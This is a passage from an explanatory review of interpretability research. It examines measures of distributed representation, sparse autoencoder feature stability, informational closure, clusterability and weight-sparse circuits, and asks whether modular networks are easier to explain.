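The paper swaps the labels for these sums. Its text uses "concept-smearedness", S_C, for nodes that hold several concepts, and "node-smearedness", S_N, for concepts spread over several nodes. But its formula for S_C adds up the overlap across nodes, and its formula for S_N adds up the overlap within nodes. Anyone who reuses the measure should check which sum each label refers to. The mistake doesn't affect the main result, because the three types of network ranked in the same order on both sums.

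Among networks that played perfectly, those made of logic gates were the least smeared, LSTMs were in between, and ordinary recurrent networks were the most smeared. The difference appeared early in evolution, when logic-gate networks began storing the block's direction in particular nodes while recurrent networks used nearly all of theirs. In LSTMs, the amount of information each node held about the direction kept changing over the generations. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from wiring, since logic gates connect only a few nodes each and evolution can rearrange them, whereas nearly everything in the other two types is connected to everything else.

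Hintze and colleagues also tested each network with unreliable sensors, which sometimes gave a random 0 or 1 instead of the true reading. Logic-gate networks were the most robust to this noise and recurrent networks the least. They conclude that smeared representations make networks more vulnerable to noise. The evidence is thin because they fitted their regression line to only three points, the averages of the three network types. The types also differ in their wiring and in whether their states are binary or continuous, and either difference could affect how they respond to noise. Comparing more and less smeared networks of a single type would be a better test.

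Networks with some smearing can perform better on average than networks with almost none. *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) used a search that kept the best network found for each combination of R and smearedness. Average performance was highest at smearedness between 3.6 and 4.5 in the block task, and between 2.7 and 3.6 in a task of comparing two numbers.

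The four causes of distributed representation affect the measure very differently. The table gives the measure's values for small examples in which the present sensor readings are unrelated to everything else. In the third row, exactly one of three features is active, as in the InfoM calculation above.

| Code | Overlap within nodes (bits) | Overlap across nodes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for each node | 0 | 0 |
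| Nodes x + y and x − y | 1 | 1 |
| Three features in two nodes | 3.51 | 1.42 |
| Two copies of one factor | 0 | 1 |
| One factor, as the XOR of two nodes | 0 | 0 |

Smearedness detects the first three kinds of spread but doesn't reliably distinguish them. It doesn't detect synergy, so a factor that exists only in the combination of two nodes gets the same score as perfectly separate nodes. The totals also grow with the number of nodes and with R. Ten copies of a factor would have an overlap of 45 bits, because there are 45 pairs. A network may therefore seem more smeared only because it represents more about the world.

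### When information and ablation disagree

Redundancy and synergy explain why recordings and ablation can pick out different neurons. Hintze and Adami note that a neuron can carry information and still be dispensable because another neuron carries the same information, and that disturbing a neuron with no information can still disrupt the output. In their example, a neuron's activation is always 1. Forcing it to 1 changes nothing, so the neuron seems to have no function, but forcing it to −1 may have a large effect.

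| Role of the neuron | Information about the output, alone (bits) | Effect of ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sole carrier of a bit | 1 | Output lost |
| One of two copies, either of which is enough | 1 | None |
| Copy with no connection to the output | 1 | None |
| One of two nodes whose XOR is the output | 0 | Output lost |
| Constant | 0 | Depends on the replacement value |

Neither column is enough to identify a neuron's role. The second and third rows are the same in both columns, but removing only the other copy would have no effect in the second row and would lose the output in the third. Hintze and Adami cite Bohm and colleagues in support of the disagreement. Bohm and colleagues did not ablate neurons, so their networks provide likely cases, not a direct comparison. In the network that delays a bit by XOR, each of the last two nodes holds 0 bits about the delayed output, but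 fixing either one would make that output right only half the time, no better than guessing.

Another of their networks had the opposite problem, in that the recorded information pointed to too many nodes. In a version of the block task, either of two sets of three nodes perfectly predicted the next state of one memory node. The sets shared two nodes, and the third was a sensor in one set and a memory node in the other. Bohm and colleagues could often rule out one of the sets in such cases by checking the wiring, but here both had the necessary connections. Setting that sensor and that memory node to conflicting values could show which one mattered.

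They tested the effect of random mutations by making 100 mutants of each perfect network. Networks with more complicated information flow lost more performance on average. This held for both logic gates and recurrent networks, and the recurrent networks all had the same number of weights to mutate. The result suggests that fragmented information is fragile, but a mutation can change several parts of a network at once, so the test doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

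### Learned features as units

Since neurons are often poor units, many researchers measure directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations, a, as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active it is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match the activations while keeping most of the f_i at zero. There can be more features than neurons, so in the example of three features in two neurons, a good autoencoder would find all three directions. One could then calculate InfoM, leakage or the information sent between modules using features instead of neurons.

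The result depends on k, the number of features that may be active at once. For example, suppose a factor x is the XOR of two binary neurons. If k is 2, one feature per neuron is enough to reproduce every state, and each feature holds 0 bits about x, just as each neuron does. If k is 1, the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each of the three states in which at least one neuron is active, and each feature holds 0.31 bits about x. This makes the synergy partly visible, but it requires three features instead of two, and n binary neurons would require 2ⁿ − 1.

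A good unit should also reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common way to check this, taken from Paulo and Belrose. The method pairs the features of two autoencoders and measures the cosine of the angle between their directions. In the strictest version, a feature counts as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back both have a cosine above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner.

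A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of almost 46 degrees. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are usually much further apart, but this is still a loose standard for a unit of measurement. If x and y are perpendicular and equally long, the directions x and x + y are 45 degrees apart, so the test could accept a feature that mixes two factors equally as a match for a feature that represents only one.

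The stability of features varies greatly with the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on up to a billion tokens. After a billion tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable across random starts when k was 64, and about 56 percent when k was 128. When k was 256, almost none were stable, and more training made little difference.

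Researchers can predict which features will be stable without training several autoencoders. A predictor using six statistics from a single run, with k at 64, ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. Using only how closely other features crowd around a feature worked almost as well. A researcher could then restrict a measure to the more reliable features, although the measure would leave out the rest of what the network represents.

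*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that omission matters. Across several models and types of autoencoder, stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, however, they reflected subspaces of a few dimensions that recurred from one run to the next, even though the individual directions within those subspaces changed.

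Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset where each true feature occupied several dimensions. A simple example is the time of day, which a network might represent as a position on a circle. Many sets of directions can describe the same circle, and two autoencoders may learn different ones. This is the problem of axes again, within a small subspace. A fairly simple remedy is to treat the whole subspace as one unit, because the information it holds about anything else doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

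The small effect of removing a single unstable feature may be misleading, because features, like neurons, can be redundant. If several features cover the same subspace, removing one may have little effect even if removing all of them would have a large one.

Combined ablations can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examined learned features in a network trained on gene activity in individual cells. In a companion study of 20 pairs of features from shared biological pathways, removing both features had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper interprets this as redundancy and finds that it increases when three features are removed. By the test described earlier, however, removing two backup copies has an effect larger than the sum, and one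 would expect a smaller effect if both features were needed for the same thing. The result does show that the features' effects overlap, so one can't treat them as independent parts.

Those features were also far from self-contained. In one layer, the most connected feature had 2,138 links in the paper's map of causal effects, and three of the seven most connected had no known biological meaning. Replacing neurons with features can make individual units easier to label but still leave them heavily dependent on one another.

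Features are also incomplete, since their sum only approximates the activations. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million learned features. The model's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Later autoencoders may leave a smaller remainder, but any remainder affects a measure of closure or leakage. If M includes only the features, the remainder belongs to E, and information that travels through it will appear to come from outside M.

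Parameter decomposition avoids some of this by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. One version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), looks for simple components that add up to the network's original weights. On any given input, most of the components should be removable without changing the output. Because the components add up to the weights, a successful decomposition leaves little of the network unexplained. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with superposition.

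Recovering a known answer is a necessary test, but it doesn't show that components found in a large language model would be stable from run to run, which many autoencoder features are not. The training also relies on finding components that the network doesn't need on a given input, so two components that could each perform the same function would cause the same difficulty as two copied neurons.

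## Whether self-contained parts make a network easier to explain

Dividing a network into parts helps to explain it only if a researcher can understand the parts separately. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. If a part exchanges little with the rest of the network, a researcher can study it alone.
2. A part studied alone is simpler than the whole network.
3. The explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.

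All three are plausible, but none of them always holds.

### Studying a part alone

The number of bits a part receives is a poor guide to how much those bits matter. Suppose a part takes two numbers and adds them if a signal from elsewhere is 0, but multiplies them if the signal is 1. The signal is only one bit, yet a researcher who studied the part with the signal fixed at 0 would wrongly conclude that it only adds. Researchers can safely study a part alone only after varying everything it receives, even if it receives very little.

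Weights can mislead in the opposite direction, by strongly connecting components that never interact on real data. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, discusses these interference weights, which arise because the components read and write through the same limited set of dimensions. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a graph of the weights would show the features as connected, because a unit that reads one feature has a connection of strength −0.5 to each of the others. But the ReLU cancels the effect of these connections when only one feature is active.

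### Whether a part is simpler than the whole

Golechha and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect modular layers to be simpler. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a layer of 20 units has up to 2²⁰ patterns of activity, about a million, and computes a different linear function in each. If the layer consists of two separate modules of ten units, a researcher can examine each module on its own. Each has at most 1,024 patterns, so there are at most 2,048 to examine, although the layer as a whole can still be in any of the million combinations.

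But fewer patterns don't guarantee a short explanation. Networks that had memorised random labels for random images were clusterable, yet what a cluster in such a network does presumably can't be described briefly. A whole can also be simpler than its parts. In one of the evolved networks described earlier, the circuit only delays a binary value, while its nodes compute XORs that seem pointless individually.

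### When a description is closed

The third premise can fail even if every explanation of a part is correct. Researchers usually summarize what a part does, such as "these units detect whether two inputs match", and ignore the rest of its activity. If later parts respond to the ignored activity, the summaries won't predict what the network does.

Informational closure provides a test for this. Let X be the complete state of a system and Y a summary of it. The summary is closed if

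I(Y';X|Y) = 0,

so that someone who knows only the summary can predict the next summary as well as someone who knows every detail. The formula resembles non-closure, but X is the detail underneath Y, not an environment outside it. Biehl and colleagues call this condition weak informational closure. As an example, take a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then starts again.

| Summary of the counter, Y | I(Y';X\|Y) in bits |
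|---|---|
| Whether the number is odd | 0 |
| The remainder after dividing by 3 | 0 |
| Whether the number is 0 | 0.60 |
| Whether the number is at least 3 | 0.92 |
| The same label for every number | 0 |

Knowing that the number is below 3 isn't enough to predict the next summary, because 0 and 1 lead to another number below 3 but 2 does not. The summary in the last row is trivially closed, like the unit stuck at 0.

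Biehl and colleagues also define a strong version, I(Y';X'|Y) = 0. If Y is a function of X, the summary Y must determine its own next value exactly. A coin tossed again at every step is weakly closed, because no detail of the present state helps predict the next toss, but not strongly closed.

Another advantage of a closed summary is that the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible is a simplified version of the corresponding model for the full system, as *Software in the natural world* (2024) proves. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) accordingly treats closed levels as self-contained levels that can be described in their own terms.

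The successive layers of a feed-forward network can be treated as time steps. A layer's full activations determine the next layer, so I(Y';X|Y) equals H(Y'|Y), the uncertainty that remains about the next layer's summary once the current layer's summary is known. Unlike leakage, this quantity is not automatically zero in a deterministic network, and it is finite if the summary takes finitely many values. It can therefore help distinguish good descriptions of a trained network from bad ones.

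Closure on recorded data may still be accidental. If two units always agree in normal use, a summary that includes only one can be closed even though the next layer uses the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require a description to hold under interventions. Intervening on the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the high-level description and running it.

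Their example is a small network that takes two pairs of binary inputs and computes whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 exactly when the first two inputs match. The high-level variable is whether the two units are equal. If the inputs are random, either unit alone provides only 0.31 bits of information about this variable.

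Geiger and colleagues also show how much the parts one finds depend on the choice of variables. In a second system, one variable records whether the first pair match and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. A one-to-one change of variables turns this system into the circuit with two separate comparisons. If every such change were acceptable, one could find self-contained parts in almost any system, so the argument for studying parts needs some limit on how researchers may define them.

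### Descriptions that determine the output

A summary can also predict its own future yet omit information that determines the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a condition that rules this out. If M is the network's internal state and O its output, a summary Y of M is causally complete when some function computes O from Y alone. It follows that I(O;M|Y) = 0, which is the closure condition with the output in place of the next summary. The map from M to Y must also be simple, for example linear, because an unrestricted map could itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

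Li and colleagues suggest the example of a network trained on modular addition, which outputs the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number. With 113 as the fixed number, 100 and 20 give 7. The pair of inputs is a complete summary, and so is the remainder, but neither explains how the network gets from one to the other. To exclude such cases, Li and colleagues add two conditions, that no comparably simple function can read the summary from the input and that none can read it from the output. The interesting summaries are between the input and the output. Neel Nanda and others had found that such a network represents numbers as angles on several circles and adds the angles, and the total angle determines the remainder.

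Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete summary in ChatGPT. They define weaker versions in which the summary determines only one aspect of the output, or does so only for some inputs. An example of the first version is a neuron in a network that wrote product reviews one character at a time. Fixing its activation at 0 made the reviews negative and fixing it at 1 made them positive, but the neuron didn't determine the next character.

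### Variables that a task requires

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, starts from a task instead of a network and defines the task closure as the smallest set of variables needed to answer a given family of questions about a system up to a given time ahead. This set can be much smaller than what the sensors show, or larger. For example, a sensor might record only a swinging pendulum's position, but predicting the next position also requires knowing which way it is moving.

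Vakalis tested whether world models, which are networks that learn to predict what they will observe, acquire these variables in environments where the variables were known in advance. In the main experiments, a few slowly changing variables determined part of a 64 × 64 image, and a distracting pattern that varied much more determined the rest. A linear readout of the image recovered about 85 percent of the variation in the variables. The model's state contained far less of this variation when training mainly rewarded the model for reconstructing the image, because the distracting pattern mattered more for reconstruction.

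Adding a prediction target helped, but only for as many variables as the target covered. The state contained about 10 percent of the variation in four variables when the target was a single weighted sum of them, and 77 percent when all four were targets. The number of variables the state acquired rose from one to four as the number of independent predictions did. Giving a single prediction more weight in training did not add a second variable.

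Another experiment shows most directly that good reconstruction isn't enough. A hidden coefficient controlled how closely each observation resembled the one before, so estimating it required comparing successive observations. A readout of the observations recovered 81 percent of the coefficient's variation. None of the five models trained without the coefficient as a target contained a detectable trace of it, although one held the current observation almost perfectly. Knowing the coefficient would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3 percent. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a target, one model learned it, but another memorised the training examples until Vakalis gave the target ten times as much weight.

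These environments are small and artificial, and a variable below the detection threshold may still be weakly present. Even so, the results are a reason for caution in judging a description by how much of the activity it reproduces, as researchers often do with learned features. The task may depend on the part left out, even if that part is small.

The models also differed in how they acquired a variable that was available from either a single observation or a sequence of responses to known actions. They relied on the single observation even where removing the sequence would have increased the loss more. Where learning from the sequence was only just possible, 9 of 20 training runs with the same design and data succeeded. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another.

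### Training a network to have clusters

If self-contained parts help, training a network to have them should make it easier to explain. Golechha and colleagues trained networks to maximise a clusterability score, the share of squared weight inside clusters, while minimising prediction errors. The clusters were arbitrary groups of equal size, because starting from clusters found in the network made no lasting difference. The table gives the scores for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

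| Number of clusters | Expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or more clusters, the original model was about as entangled as expected by chance. The other experiments used image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer for modular addition, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. The loss of accuracy varied. The modular-addition network solved its task completely with all its components fully clustered. The paper's conclusion reports no overall loss of performance, but the modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one.

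The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections until only those needed to recognise it remained. The resulting circuits had 61 percent more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The penalty could not have produced this difference just by deleting connections between clusters, because there are too few of them. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 among 271,424 parameters, although that seems to be the number within clusters. A 64 × 64 layer with four equal clusters has 3,072 connections between clusters, which is still only about 1 percent of the network's parameters.

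However, the clusters did not specialise more. The researchers tested this by switching off one cluster at a time, and then all but one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups of units in the ordinary network specialised in classes too. In Gemma, hardly any group specialised in a type of chemistry question, with or without the extra training. The evidence from GPT-2 is unclear because the main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether the same graph shows that fewer or more clusters in the modular model could solve a given example alone.

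Training for clusterability therefore established the first premise, at least as far as one can tell from the weights, and gave some support to the second. It did little to support the third, because knowing that a cluster is separate doesn't help much if nobody can say what it is for.

### Training a network to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited how many connections each unit has rather than where those connections go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

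They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that could still perform the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. They measured interpretability by counting the connections within this set, called a circuit, and averaging the count over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

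The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the type to the end of the string. In another task, the model had to decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in the complete model and in similarly capable dense models. Correctly predicting new behavior is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit.

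Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that no interference weights remain, but "at a terrible cost" in training.

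The circuits are also connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the components left out of its simplified description have another 1,217. A small circuit needs few parts for a particular task, but those parts may also do other things.

### Small circuits that mislead

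In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks only two of them did, and only slightly. The circuits also looked interpretable, but they didn't always match what the complete model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, nodes played a different role than in the complete model. One node detected questions only after the rest of the network had been removed.

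Another test examined whether circuits generalise to new sentences. The model was given sentences about two people and had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. The complete model gave the correct word an average probability of 0.81 when the genders were the same, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found an accurate circuit, but many of those circuits used the second name and failed completely on same-gender sentences.

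These results undermine the search method more than they undermine sparse training, as Drori acknowledges. Most of the experiments also replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages gave larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and these may have been more faithful. Even so, a program that can remove any nodes may still find a combination whose errors cancel, producing a small circuit that doesn't explain the network.

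Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a test that doesn't depend on circuits. They removed one weight at a time, found the words whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered no more than 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and work on ten new samples.

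| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because those models have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity seems to make individual weights easier to describe, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

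Looking for sparse connections in an existing model takes less compute than training a sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each intermediate coordinate serves as a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method's circuits had fewer connections than those from competing methods, with less than 1 percent of the data. However, Yan and colleagues also judge the method mainly by circuit size, and they measure each circuit against the approximated model instead of the original.

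### Does a modularity score predict ease of explanation?

None of these studies gave people networks with different modularity scores and measured how well they could explain them. Gao and colleagues came closest when they examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They were optimistic that someone could understand the quotation-mark circuit, which has 41 connections, without seeing examples from the task. They expected this to be harder for the bracket circuit and for a circuit with 100 connections that tracks a variable's type. This is the order one would hope for, but they based these judgements partly on the numbers of connections, and they had chosen the tasks for their apparent simplicity.

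Circuit size is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite evidence that larger models use more components to carry out the same algorithm. Their method compares the internal representations of two models while varying components that don't affect the task. On a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If one explanation covers both a small and a large Pythia model, the larger circuit takes more work to find but is no harder to understand.

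A low modularity score doesn't rule out small circuits either, because a densely connected network can still use only a few of its connections for a given task. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features in ordinary language models, which weren't trained to be modular.

On present evidence, a modularity score predicts at most how much of a network a researcher will have to search, and only when the score reflects how the parts affect one another on real inputs. It doesn't predict whether what the researcher finds can be described briefly. A direct test would be to have people explain parts of networks with different scores, then use each explanation to predict the network's mistakes on new inputs, as researchers did with the bracket circuit for long lists.
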